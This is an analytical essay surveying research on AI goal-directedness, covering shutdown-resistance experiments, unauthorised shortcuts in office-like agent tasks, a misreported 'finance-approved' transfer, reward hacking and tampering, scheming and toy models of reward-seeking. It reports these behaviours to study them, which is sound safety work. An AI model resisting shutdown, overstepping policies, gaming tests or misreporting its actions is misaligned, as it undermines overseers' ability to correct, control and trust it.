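Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were trying to work out which of two conflicting instructions mattered more. The company's interpretability team rebuilt the experiment and ran it 1,000 times per condition on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the original instructions, the model complied in 7% of runs. By Palisade's standard, this figure overstates the model's resistance, because the team counted anything except running the command at once as a failure, including harmless steps such as saving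 the answers. When the team warned the model in advance that it must allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining runs, the model's written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress, and the model sometimes tried to disable the shutdown script.

Gemini's compliance reached 100% when the team explained that shutdown took priority over the maths and that the model should comply by running the command. It stayed at 100% when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. Given the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Gemini never failed in 1,000 runs, but its true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3%.

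In another condition, the team restored the original instructions but moved the shutdown request to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. A model that valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist as before. The result fits outcome-seeking well, provided that the outcome is the task in the prompt, because shutdown could no longer stop the model from finishing the maths.

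Some readers of the post thought it missed the point. One argued that the models had inferred that staying on would help with their task, but had given explicit instructions more weight. On this view, a developer can forbid any particular unwanted means in the prompt, but cannot list them all. A member of the DeepMind team replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. The convergence is narrow if a model resists shutdown because of the particular task it has been given, and general if training has given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thought narrow convergence and instruction-following explained all the results. The reader answered that the general kind is just the narrow kind repeated across many tasks by a model that does more reasoning.

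They largely agree about what happened in the experiment but disagree about what more capable models will do. A better test would train a goal into a model and then request a shutdown under a prompt that mentions no task. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another way to avoid the conflicting instructions: looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions, such as a model judging the same replacement differently depending on whether it would be the one replaced.

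It is also unclear whether outcome training causes the behaviour. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Palisade's researchers suggested that reinforcement learning on maths and coding may be part of the cause. But they tested only finished models and could not compare a model before and after such training.

### When the official route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) introduced a test with clearer rules and lower stakes. The researchers gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent has to keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall, and could take credits from another team without the approval that the finance policy requires. Each task had eight versions, and each model ran every version three times, for a total of 1,680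 runs.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did it. The versions of the tasks reveal more than the average:

| Change to the task | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| The official route no longer works | Up 15.7 points, from 4 to 37 of 210 runs |
| The rules permit the shortcut | Up 6.2 points |
| The permitted shortcut no longer helps | Down 7.6 points from when it helped |
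| The prompt calls the task critical | No change |

Models took a permitted shortcut less often when it was useless, as an outcome-seeker would. The order of their actions also fits outcome-seeking, since the model tried the official route before the shortcut in 74 of the 83 cases that a log review confirmed.

But when the official route was blocked, the models still stayed within the rules in 173 of 210 runs, usually leaving the task unfinished. When both were 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 transferred another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. Assuming that models simply try to finish the task therefore leads to the wrong prediction for GPT-5.5. Its goal has to include obeying the policy, or the policy has to be treated as a limit on how it pursues that goal.

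A few final reports also misdescribed what the model had done. Gemini Flash, for example, called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". One would expect this from an agent that aims at apparent success, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such mismatches do not establish deliberate deception. A model could also misreport its actions because it lost track of them.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

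All these experiments change a situation and infer a goal from how the model responds. Several researchers have tried to make that inference precise. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe a system either as a device, which is a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which optimises a goal. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone.

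Suppose a program has a fault in one of two files, and a coding model can read both before it chooses which to edit. We put the fault in file A five times and in file B five times. The model edits the faulty file in nine trials, and in the tenth it edits A when the fault is in B. On the agent hypothesis, it edits the file whose repair it expects to make the program work. On the device hypothesis, it edits A whatever it reads. If we allow each hypothesis a 10% error rate, the first predicts nine of the ten choices correctly and the second predicts six. The ratio of their likelihoods is

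$$\frac{0.9^9 \times 0.1}{0.9^6 \times 0.1^4} = 9^3 = 729$$

Someone who started with even odds should now favour the agent description by 729 to 1. If the fault had been in A every time, both hypotheses would have predicted the same choices and the odds would have stayed even. CoinRun left the same ambiguity because the coin was at the end of every level.

The answer depends on which devices the comparison includes. "Edit the file that the error message names" is also a device, and it predicts as well as the agent hypothesis if the messages are always right. To tell the two apart, we would need some trials with a misleading message that a careful reader of the code could recognize as wrong.

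MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal. They call the measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single choice among $|A|$ options, one can write it as

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log_2 \frac{1}{|A|}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid s,a]}$$

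Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour and $U$ is the goal under consideration, written as a score for each outcome. $\pi_\beta$ is an imaginary agent that chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero and pursues $U$ more single-mindedly as $\beta$ grows. The formula uses the $\beta$ for which $\pi_\beta$ best predicts the system's actual choices, and compares those predictions with random guessing.

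In the example, let $U$ be 1 if the model edits the faulty file and 0 otherwise. The best-fitting imaginary agent edits the right file 90% of the time, as the model did, and the measure comes to

$$0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

out of a possible 1. A model that always edited A would score 0 on these trials, and 1 if the fault were always in A.

We can also use the measure to compare possible goals. Suppose a model must choose between two programs, only one of which works. In half of the trials, a faulty test fails the working program and passes the other one. In the rest, the working program passes and the other fails. A model that always picks the program that passes scores one bit for the goal of passing tests. It picks the working program only half the time, so it scores 0 for the goal of picking working programs. But someone has to propose the goals to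 compare, and if $U$ can reward the actions themselves, any fixed behaviour counts as perfectly goal-directed towards doing what it does.

Neither measure separates a lack of ability from a lack of effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tried to do this by testing a model's abilities on subtasks, predicting its score on the whole task if it used them fully, and comparing that with its actual score. For example, if random choices would score 20, full use of the model's abilities would score 90, and the model scores 62, it has covered $(62-20)/(90-20)$, or 60%, of the distance between random choices and full use of its abilities.

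"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. Most models were not fully goal-directed, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only moderately. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its performance on them. This partly supports treating goal-directedness as a trait of a model, although the goal in every test came from the prompt.

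### How far the goal reaches

A model can be good at a task without having a broad goal. For example, an agent that overcomes every obstacle to moving a database may have no goal that lasts beyond the session. Ngo and colleagues expect capable models to acquire broad goals, partly because these can be simpler to represent. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. "Follow instructions" is a simpler rule than "follow instructions in English". But a goal that applies across languages may not extend over time or permit a wider range of means. The same model could, for example, follow instructions in every language and have no goal beyond the current conversation.

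A model can sometimes work on a long project without having a long-term aim. Suppose a manager directs a six-month project and rates the model's work every hour by how much it seems to help, and training rewards the model for high ratings. Seen from outside, the manager and model together keep steering towards the project's end state, so as a system they want it in Soares's sense, but the model itself may want only the manager's approval. It is still unclear whether such a system can compete with an agent that plans the six months itself, and Soares's argument depends on the answer.

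Wanting an outcome also doesn't imply pursuing it at any cost. A critical review beneath Soares's post notes that an AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that integrity could win when the two conflict. GPT-5.5's unfinished budget task is consistent with that.

The most important limit is that the goal may come from the prompt. A model that works around obstacles to whatever its prompt requests satisfies Soares's definition, but people can redirect it by changing the prompt. Soares warns that a system built to overcome obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. This holds in general only if the model keeps a goal from task to task, and the shutdown experiments provide little evidence that models do this.

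Outcome training gives some reason to expect the redirectable kind of outcome-seeker. One task may be to make a calendar, the next to write a proof, and the next to speed up a database query. No single end state earns reward on all of them, but picking up the target from the context and pursuing it persistently does, so this is the disposition that the long-task argument supports best. The argument leaves open whether the model takes the target to be what the user meant, what the tests check, or what will look finished.

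The difference between a goal given in a prompt and one the model carries from task to task also shrinks as tasks get longer. An agent that works on one instruction for a month, and passes it on to its helpers in written notes, has a reason to avoid interruption throughout that month.

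## The case for treating models as reward-seekers

A model that persistently pursues what its prompt asks for will do well on most training tasks. But it will lose reward when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, as happens for the year 1900 in the calendar task. A model that works out what the grader rewards and does it won't lose that reward. If training produces such models, we can predict what they will do by asking what they believe will score well.

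### One rule for every task

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra warned in 2022 that a model trained on many kinds of task could learn to "play the training game", doing whatever earns a high score. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later distinguished models that aim at the grading process from models that aim at the thing it rewards. He compares them to engineers who produce the same widget designs, as long as performance reviews are accurate, even though one cares about the widgets and another about the review.

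Carlsmith thinks reward is a natural goal to expect because training can correct most of the alternatives. Suppose a model becomes curious, which helps on many research tasks. Developers can give it a task where following its curiosity wastes time, and the low reward will weaken the curiosity. No task can weaken the goal of getting reward in this way, at least in a model that understands the grader, because the update reinforces whatever serves that goal.

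Training on varied tasks favours broad goals, because a narrow goal doesn't apply to every task. The goal "do what the user wants" applies to almost all of them, but if the graders are wrong on 30 of a thousand kinds of task, a model with that goal loses reward on those 30. The model could learn a separate exception for each, but the goal "do what this grader rewards" needs no exceptions and also applies to tasks the model has never seen.

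This reasoning rules out only goals that sometimes conflict with what graders reward. In another of Carlsmith's examples, training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that wants any gold object loses reward once gold cupcakes are easier to reach than coins, but a model that wants gold coins never does. Reward-seeking has an advantage over coin-seeking only if graders reward such different things that no simpler description covers them all. The conflicts also have to be common enough for training to remove the other goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that a wrong goal can survive training if it rarely loses the model any reward, and the same is true of a good goal that flawed graders rarely penalise.

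Developers can also reduce the penalty on good goals. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that it is allowed to exploit the grader, so a model that does so is still following instructions. Partly because of such techniques, Redwood Research thinks fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. But in a later essay on their risks, it finds that misbehaviour in current models, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. It gives the examples of hardcoding test cases, training on the test set and downplaying problems.

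### A toy model of many environments

*Physics of RL* expresses the argument from variety as a set of equations. An environment here is a training task and its grader. The essay defines a reward-seeker as a model that, across a set of environments, habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly. This is narrower than a behavioural definition, because a model could follow the grader's preferences without spelling this out.

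In environment $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability that an attempt involves reasoning about reward. Let $s_i$ be the expected reward of such attempts, and let $l_i$ be the expected reward of all others, which depends on "local" skill at that task. The expected reward overall is

$$R_i = p_i s_i + (1-p_i)\,l_i$$

Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1, of an underlying number: $p_i=\sigma(z_i)$, $s_i=\sigma(x_i)$ and $l_i=\sigma(y_i)$. If training on a single environment moves each underlying number in the direction that increases expected reward, the numbers change at these rates:

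$$\dot z = \alpha_z\,p(1-p)(s-l), \qquad \dot x = \alpha_x\,p\,s(1-s), \qquad \dot y = \alpha_y\,(1-p)\,l(1-l)$$

*Physics of RL* calls the constants $\alpha$ learnabilities. In the left-hand equation, reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as the skill gap $s-l$ is positive, meaning that it gets more reward than the alternative. In the other two, each kind of attempt improves in proportion to how often the model makes it. Reward-seeking can therefore win in a single environment if it starts with higher reward and local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it starts with equal reward but improves much faster.

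Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, these attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4, and all learnabilities are 1. Then $\dot z$ is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.2$, or about 0.002, while $\dot y$ is $0.99 \times 0.4 \times 0.6$, or about 0.24. At first, local skill grows about 120 times as fast as the tendency to reason about reward. The other attempts may well come to earn as much reward before the model has tried reward-seeking often enough to learn it.

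More environments change this if what the model learns in one carries over to others. With $N$ identical environments and a transfer rate $c$ between each pair, each learnability is multiplied by $1+(N-1)c$. If the tendency to reason about reward transferred fully and local skill did not transfer at all, both would start growing at the same rate with 120 environments. If the model had initially reasoned about reward in only 0.1% of attempts, equal growth rates would require 1,200 environments.

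Reward-seeking can start out rare and still win if training includes enough varied environments. *Physics of RL* calculates the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training. On a log-log plot, this number follows a roughly straight line against the initial probability of reward-seeking. The pattern held in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that varied in difficulty and in how similar they were to each other.

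The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward improves scores on average and that it transfers at least as well as direct skill. The essay acknowledges that several other features of the model are unrealistic. For example, the model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, and improving direct skill at a task doesn't improve the attempts that involve reasoning about reward. Relaxing this last assumption would make reward-seeking easier to learn.

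The assumption that thinking about the grader improves scores is more doubtful. It could help when a hidden test is wrong and the model has to guess what the test checks. But if the faulty test is in a file that the model can read, the model can add the special line without thinking about reward. A commenter on the essay suggested that reward-seeking might depend on local skill, in which case a model would do better to improve that skill than to do the extra reasoning.

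Another comment noted that arithmetic probably also transfers well between environments, though it has nothing to do with reward. The habit of working out what a prompt asks for would transfer at least as widely. Variety among environments is therefore a reason to expect training to favor general patterns over narrow ones, but whether the favored pattern refers to reward depends on how often the graders are wrong.

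*Physics of RL* proposes experiments that could test the equations. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward helps, fine-tune a model to reason this way more often, and train it on one environment at a time. They could then measure whether this reasoning transfers better than local skill, and whether training on several environments together lets it overtake local skill from a lower starting point.

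### The advantage of starting first

A companion calculation shows how much the starting point can matter. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a single task with several possible motives or strategies. If $\pi_k$ is the probability of strategy $k$, $r_k$ its reward and $\bar r$ the current average reward, training changes the number $\theta_k$ that controls the strategy's probability at the rate

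$$\dot\theta_k = \pi_k\,(r_k-\bar r)$$

Suppose a model acts from a wish to help in 20% of attempts and from a wish for reward in 10%. Both kinds of attempt receive a reward of 1, and the remaining 70% of attempts fail and receive 0. The average reward is 0.3, so the updates are $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$ for helping and $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$ for reward-seeking. Helping's lead grows even though both motives receive the same reward. If the starting shares were reversed, reward-seeking's lead would grow instead, and the two training runs would have identical learning curves.

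Geodesic also gives the two strategies different rewards. An honest attempt earns 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while an exploit always earns 1. If exploits are rare at first, the model learns to solve the tasks honestly and switches to the exploit only after much more training. When the simulation draws a small sample of attempts at each step, as real training does, runs from the same starting point can end with different strategies by chance.

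So a low starting probability is a serious obstacle to reward-seeking, but not a permanent one if reward-seeking earns more reward. Geodesic's calculation covers only one task, so it leaves out the transfer between tasks that the argument from variety depends on. Both sets of equations make hypotheses precise, but neither is evidence of what happens in a language model.

### Which reward, and over what period

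The classic reward-seeker seeks a high reward on the current episode, which does not always correspond to one conversation. For example, if developers train a model to confess after a task whether it exploited the grader, and score the confession separately, the confession is a separate episode. A model that seeks reward only on the current episode would then exploit the grader during the task and, if the second grader rewards honesty, truthfully report it.

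How long a reward-seeking model thinks an episode lasts affects what it will attempt. A model that expects a score after writing one function has little reason to pursue a plan that takes weeks. If it thinks a whole deployment is one episode, a long plan to secure a high score could be worthwhile.

A model could instead care about the credit that goes to a single action. Many reinforcement learning algorithms reinforce an action at time $t$ according to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted:

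$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an agent can either earn 1 immediately or spend two steps preparing and then earn 1.2. The second option has a return of $0.9^2 \times 1.2$, or about 0.97. An agent that seeks return on the action takes the immediate reward, while one that seeks total reward on the episode prepares.

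Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode then has the same return, and the two kinds of agent behave identically. Redwood Research points out that details of training, such as PPO's limits on how much an update can change each action's probability, can still make them behave differently. It considers return-seeking somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token, because the model has so little computation to work out what would maximise the return.

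Other models might care about reward beyond the current episode, perhaps for every copy of themselves. Pre-training could encourage this, because people usually write about an AI system as one entity with one name. In the confession example, such a model might hide the exploit so that developers don't fix it and future copies can still use it. It would score worse on the confession, so training would push it either to care only about the current episode or to hide its wider aim until training can no longer change it. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it games training now to protect its future reward, even though its final goal is reward.

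An influence-seeker tries to keep shaping what the AI does in deployment, and it will give up reward if that helps. Developers might produce one by accident if they notice a reward-seeker and train against the behaviour that exposed it, because the model may learn to aim for surviving that kind of selection.

These aims lead to different predictions when no reward is in prospect:

| What the model seeks | Behaviour when it expects no reward |
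|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Acts on any remaining chance of being graded; with no such chance, this aim gives it no reason to prefer one action to another |
| Return on the action | The same, but judges each action separately |
| Reward beyond the episode | Still tries to improve its chances of reward in later episodes |
| Influence in deployment | Still behaves in whatever way it thinks will keep it in use |

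Even a small remaining chance of being graded could have a large effect on what a model does. Suppose the model assigns probability $q$ to being in training, where one action would earn $\Delta R$ more reward than another. The first action's expected advantage is $q\,\Delta R$, which is positive as long as $q$ is above zero. A model that cared only about reward would therefore choose the same action at a 1% chance of being graded as at 100%. But if it also had another motive that favoured the second action by an amount $v$, it would choose the first only when $q\,\Delta R > v$, so the other motive would determine more of its choices as grading became less likely.

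Developers may also keep training models during deployment, in which case there would be a real reward to seek. Carlsmith describes another possibility, a model that cares how a particular grading process would score its behaviour, whether or not anyone runs that process. Such a model would behave the same without a grader and would have less reason to interfere with a real one.

Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to reveal some of these aims. Developers truthfully offer the model full control of its own training inside a sealed-off copy of the system. A model that wants reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, while an influence-seeker should decline, since accepting might stop developers from deploying it. The test works only if the model believes the offer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, in almost any such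 interaction, speculated at length about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, so its responses could fit nearly any interpretation of its motives.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that "training selects for reward" does not imply "the model wants reward". If an agent earns reward for eating pizza, the policy-gradient update strengthens whatever led it to the pizza, which might be an attraction to pizza. The update itself does not give the agent a goal of receiving reward.

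Turner was responding to people who, as he saw it, treated it as true by definition that models trained on reward seek reward. He seems clearly right that it isn't. The CoinRun agents got high reward by running to the right, and Shah and colleagues' agent kept following its partner while its reward fell. But Cotra and Carlsmith don't need the claim to be true by definition. They argue that, among the many computations training could reinforce, those that track reward get reinforced in more situations. Carlsmith explicitly accepts that training on reward doesn't determine what goal a model acquires.

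Turner had also given a reason to think that reward would not become an agent's main goal. The agent would have to start pursuing reward early in training, when it would not yet know what reward was. He compared this with people, who come to value friends and happiness long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

Turner withdrew that argument in December 2025. Language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they undergo it, so a thought such as "this is what the grader will reward" can occur from the start, and training can then reinforce it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, and he gives two further reasons. One is that models have learned from their training text that clever AIs chase reward, and may act out that stereotype because they see themselves as clever AIs. He also thinks it would be easy to make a language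 model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

### Gaming a task and tampering with its reward

Turner nevertheless maintains that his main prediction has held up. Researchers often call it "reward hacking" when a coding model special-cases its tests, and many readers took the frequency of such behaviour as evidence against him. He replies that the term covers two things. In specification gaming, the model finds an unintended way to meet the letter of the task. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. He argues that almost everything people have observed is specification gaming.

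The calendar agent's special line is specification gaming, whereas editing the program that turns test results into a score would be reward tampering. Tampering that leaves the task undone is much better evidence of reward-seeking than the special line, because it has no other obvious purpose.

It is not always clear whether a model has hacked its reward. A reader of Turner's reassessment described a model that had to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. The reader thought this looked like hacking the reward, but another replied that a timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera pointed at a robot, and that falsifying its reading leaves the function unchanged.

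Turner's evidence on tampering comes from Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which researchers trained Claude on tasks with increasingly serious loopholes and then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The result is consistent with his view, but the model is now several generations old, and a reward-seeker might also have left the function alone because it didn't notice the opportunity or expected to be caught.

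More recent models have learned to exploit similar opportunities when training rewarded them for it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, used four training games with built-in flaws, including one game that allowed reward tampering. Models often learned to exploit the flaws, sometimes without any loss on standard measures of task performance. The exploits transferred to other settings only in limited ways. In several cases, they persisted longer when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had copied them from another model. These results suggest that models can learn a tendency to tamper, but the limited transfer is evidence against the idea that learning one exploit turns a model into a general reward-seeker.

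Reward-seeking without tampering is harder to test, and Turner acknowledges that there is no good experimental data on it. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs reason in text it has read, or seeking reward for the sake of some other goal. A commenter on the essay *Physics of RL* described an AI health coach rewarded based on a user's heart rate, sleep and steps. It might overwrite its reward, force the user to exercise constantly, or give sensible encouragement. The author replied that even the sensible coach could be a reward-seeker, if it encouraged the user because it had worked out that the grader would reward this.

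Turner has set out what would prove his predictions wrong. The first fails if a published result shows a model that meets three conditions. When the model must choose between getting more reward and completing the task, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, in varied settings. It acquired this preference from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. It also tries to influence the reward signal itself. The second prediction fails only if there is also evidence that the behaviour doesn't come from stereotypes about AI, such as a replication in a model whose training data contained nothing about AI.

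A model could fail to meet these demanding conditions and still seek reward in a way that matters to a forecaster. Suppose a model always worked out what its grader preferred and followed that over the user's wishes, but never tampered with the scoring program. Turner's predictions would still hold, but we would predict the model's behaviour badly if we ignored its beliefs about the grader.

### Wanting to solve the task

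A commenter on Turner's reassessment places today's models somewhere between these positions, arguing that models such as o3 "want" to solve the task in a weak sense. They sometimes find strange solutions that training never specifically rewarded but that fit their impression of what counts as solving the task. That impression is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, and it can include tampering with the code that runs the tests.

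The commenter does not think o3 would seize control of its reward if it could. o3 seems to aim to solve the task only in some kinds of coding work, and this may not be its main motivation. On this view, o3 might rewrite a test file to make a program pass, but it would have no reason to tamper with a database that only stored its past scores. We would have little reason to expect any of this behaviour in an ordinary conversation.

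Another reader asked whether this is partly because coding graders usually give only a pass or a fail, so a model has nothing more to gain once the tests pass. A numerical score, such as a program's running time, nearly always leaves room for improvement, and training on many such scores might teach models to keep trying to improve them. The model that overwrote its timer had a numerical score as its target, but we can't tell from one case whether the type of score was the reason.

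## The case for treating models as predictors of text

If a model seeks outcomes or reward, it acquired that aim during reinforcement learning. Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning changes a model so deeply. They think a chat assistant still continues text, as its base model did, and that post-training has mainly changed which character speaks in it. If they are right, we should predict what the assistant will do by asking what that character would plausibly do next.

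### How prediction produces characters

A network can't continue a document well without inferring something about its author. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When he started the network in the average state for the first type, it wrote propositions from that type's set 89% of the time. The network could write like an author with a coherent view of the toy world, although the network as a whole had no such view.

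Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 neurons came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. The neuron's value predicted with 92% accuracy whether the star rating was good or bad, although the training data included no ratings. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing this neuron at its highest or lowest value.

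In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus gave the general idea its usual name, calling a language model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The simulator governs its characters roughly as the laws of physics govern moving objects. A simulator can produce a character with almost any goal without having that goal itself.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a language model to an improvising actor who has not settled on a part. It illustrates this with a game of twenty questions, in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits every earlier answer, because it had never chosen one. Similarly, the model could still play many different characters,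 and each new line of the conversation rules some of them out.

Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models. *Janus' Simulators*, a blog essay, describes how its author extended the idea to ChatGPT. The author came to think that ChatGPT was still simulating a character, that of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, after earlier assuming that human feedback had taught it to stop simulating and start answering questions.

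Marks and colleagues named this view the persona selection model in February 2026, but they don't claim the idea is original. Their central claim is that post-training refines the Assistant roughly within the range of characters the model learned in pre-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that a persona persists across one speaker's documents, so the persona and the situation together predict behaviour. For example, a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona. The paper also warns that the Assistant comes from fragments of many speakers, so it may have values that no developer intended.

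### Why a pure predictor is indifferent to its effects

During pre-training, the model predicts each token of an existing document from the real text before it, and the loss compares its probabilities with the actual token. The model's predictions never enter the document, so they cannot make later tokens easier to predict, and training never strengthens a computation for having had that effect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls such a predictor myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best available prediction and does not distort early outputs to help later ones.

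Suppose a model is writing the next sentence of a newspaper's market column, and predicting a bank's failure would cause a run on that bank. A system that chose its forecasts to make them come true might predict the failure, but a myopic predictor writes what the columnist would most likely have written. It will also predict a losing move by a weak chess player, or end a story with the death of a schemer whose plans it has been writing.

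A text predictor that is indifferent to outcomes can still write characters who care about them. If it continues a story about a ruthless AI, it will write ruthless plans. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the simulator has no goals of its own, but they acknowledge that the distinction between pretending to act and acting matters less once the model can take actions such as sending email.

Outcome training also removes the argument's premise, because the model's own tokens are now part of the text it trains on. The update weights each of those tokens by the reward for the whole attempt, so it can make a command at step three more likely because that command made step twenty succeed. So even though the base model was indifferent to consequences, we can't infer that a coding agent trained from it is too.

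Even pure prediction can have a feedback loop across generations of models. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. Its users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. If the next model contains the same computation, training reinforces that computation because it helped shape the text. This selection is slow and indirect, but it shows that the indifference argument assumes a fixed body of text, which is no longer a safe assumption on an internet full of AI writing.

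The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a different objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that predicting an agent can be harder than being one, so a model trained on human text could become more capable than the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting the page has to factor each product. Similarly, a results section may report months of laboratory work, and the model has to guess the results from the text above them. A model that accurately predicts people's mistakes also need not be prone to them, just as an actress need not be prone to the mistakes she portrays.

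Readers disagreed about how much this proves. One pointed out that the essay's argument is about the training task, while its title is about the trained system. Turner drew the same distinction between training a model on reward and the model wanting reward. Others doubted the essay's claim that the task is harder than being a human, which depends on what being a human includes. The critics mostly accept the narrower conclusion that the loss keeps falling as a model's predictions improve beyond human ability.

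That conclusion matters to a forecaster because a character's limits may not be the model's limits. If a model writes a bug while playing a novice programmer, we can't infer that it would miss the same bug while playing an expert. Calling a model a "next-token predictor" also doesn't explain much about how it works inside. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the phrase confuses levels of description, since people are in a similar sense predictors of their next sensory input.

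### Outcome training as an update on the base model

A short derivation connects prediction with outcome training. Many forms of reinforcement learning for language models include a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. Write $\pi_0(x)$ for the starting model's probability of giving a whole answer $x$, $\pi(x)$ for the new model's probability, and $r(x)$ for the reward. The objective is

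$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the old one. The constant $\beta$ sets how much reward it takes to offset a given amount of change.

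To find the best $\pi$, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $r(x) = \beta \log e^{r(x)/\beta}$, we can move the reward inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi^*(x)} + \beta\log Z$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum is the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The result was already known in control theory, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version of the proof for agents that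 take many steps.

Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Passing multiplies an answer's weight by $e^4$, or about 55, before we divide by $Z$. The agent can pass by fixing the program or by special-casing the tests.

| | Honest fix | Special-cased tests | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, base model | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Easy task, optimum | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
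| Hard task, base model | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Hard task, optimum | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Both ways of passing earn the same reward, so training doesn't change the ratio between them. Before and after training, honest fixes outnumber special-cased tests 15 to 1 on the easy task, and special-casing leads 2 to 1 on the hard task. A smaller $\beta$ would not change these ratios. At $\beta = 0.1$, failures on the hard task almost disappear, but the passing answers are still one third honest and two thirds special-cased. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum becomes what we would get by sampling from the base model and discarding every answer that fails, so the base model determines how common each kind of passing answer is.

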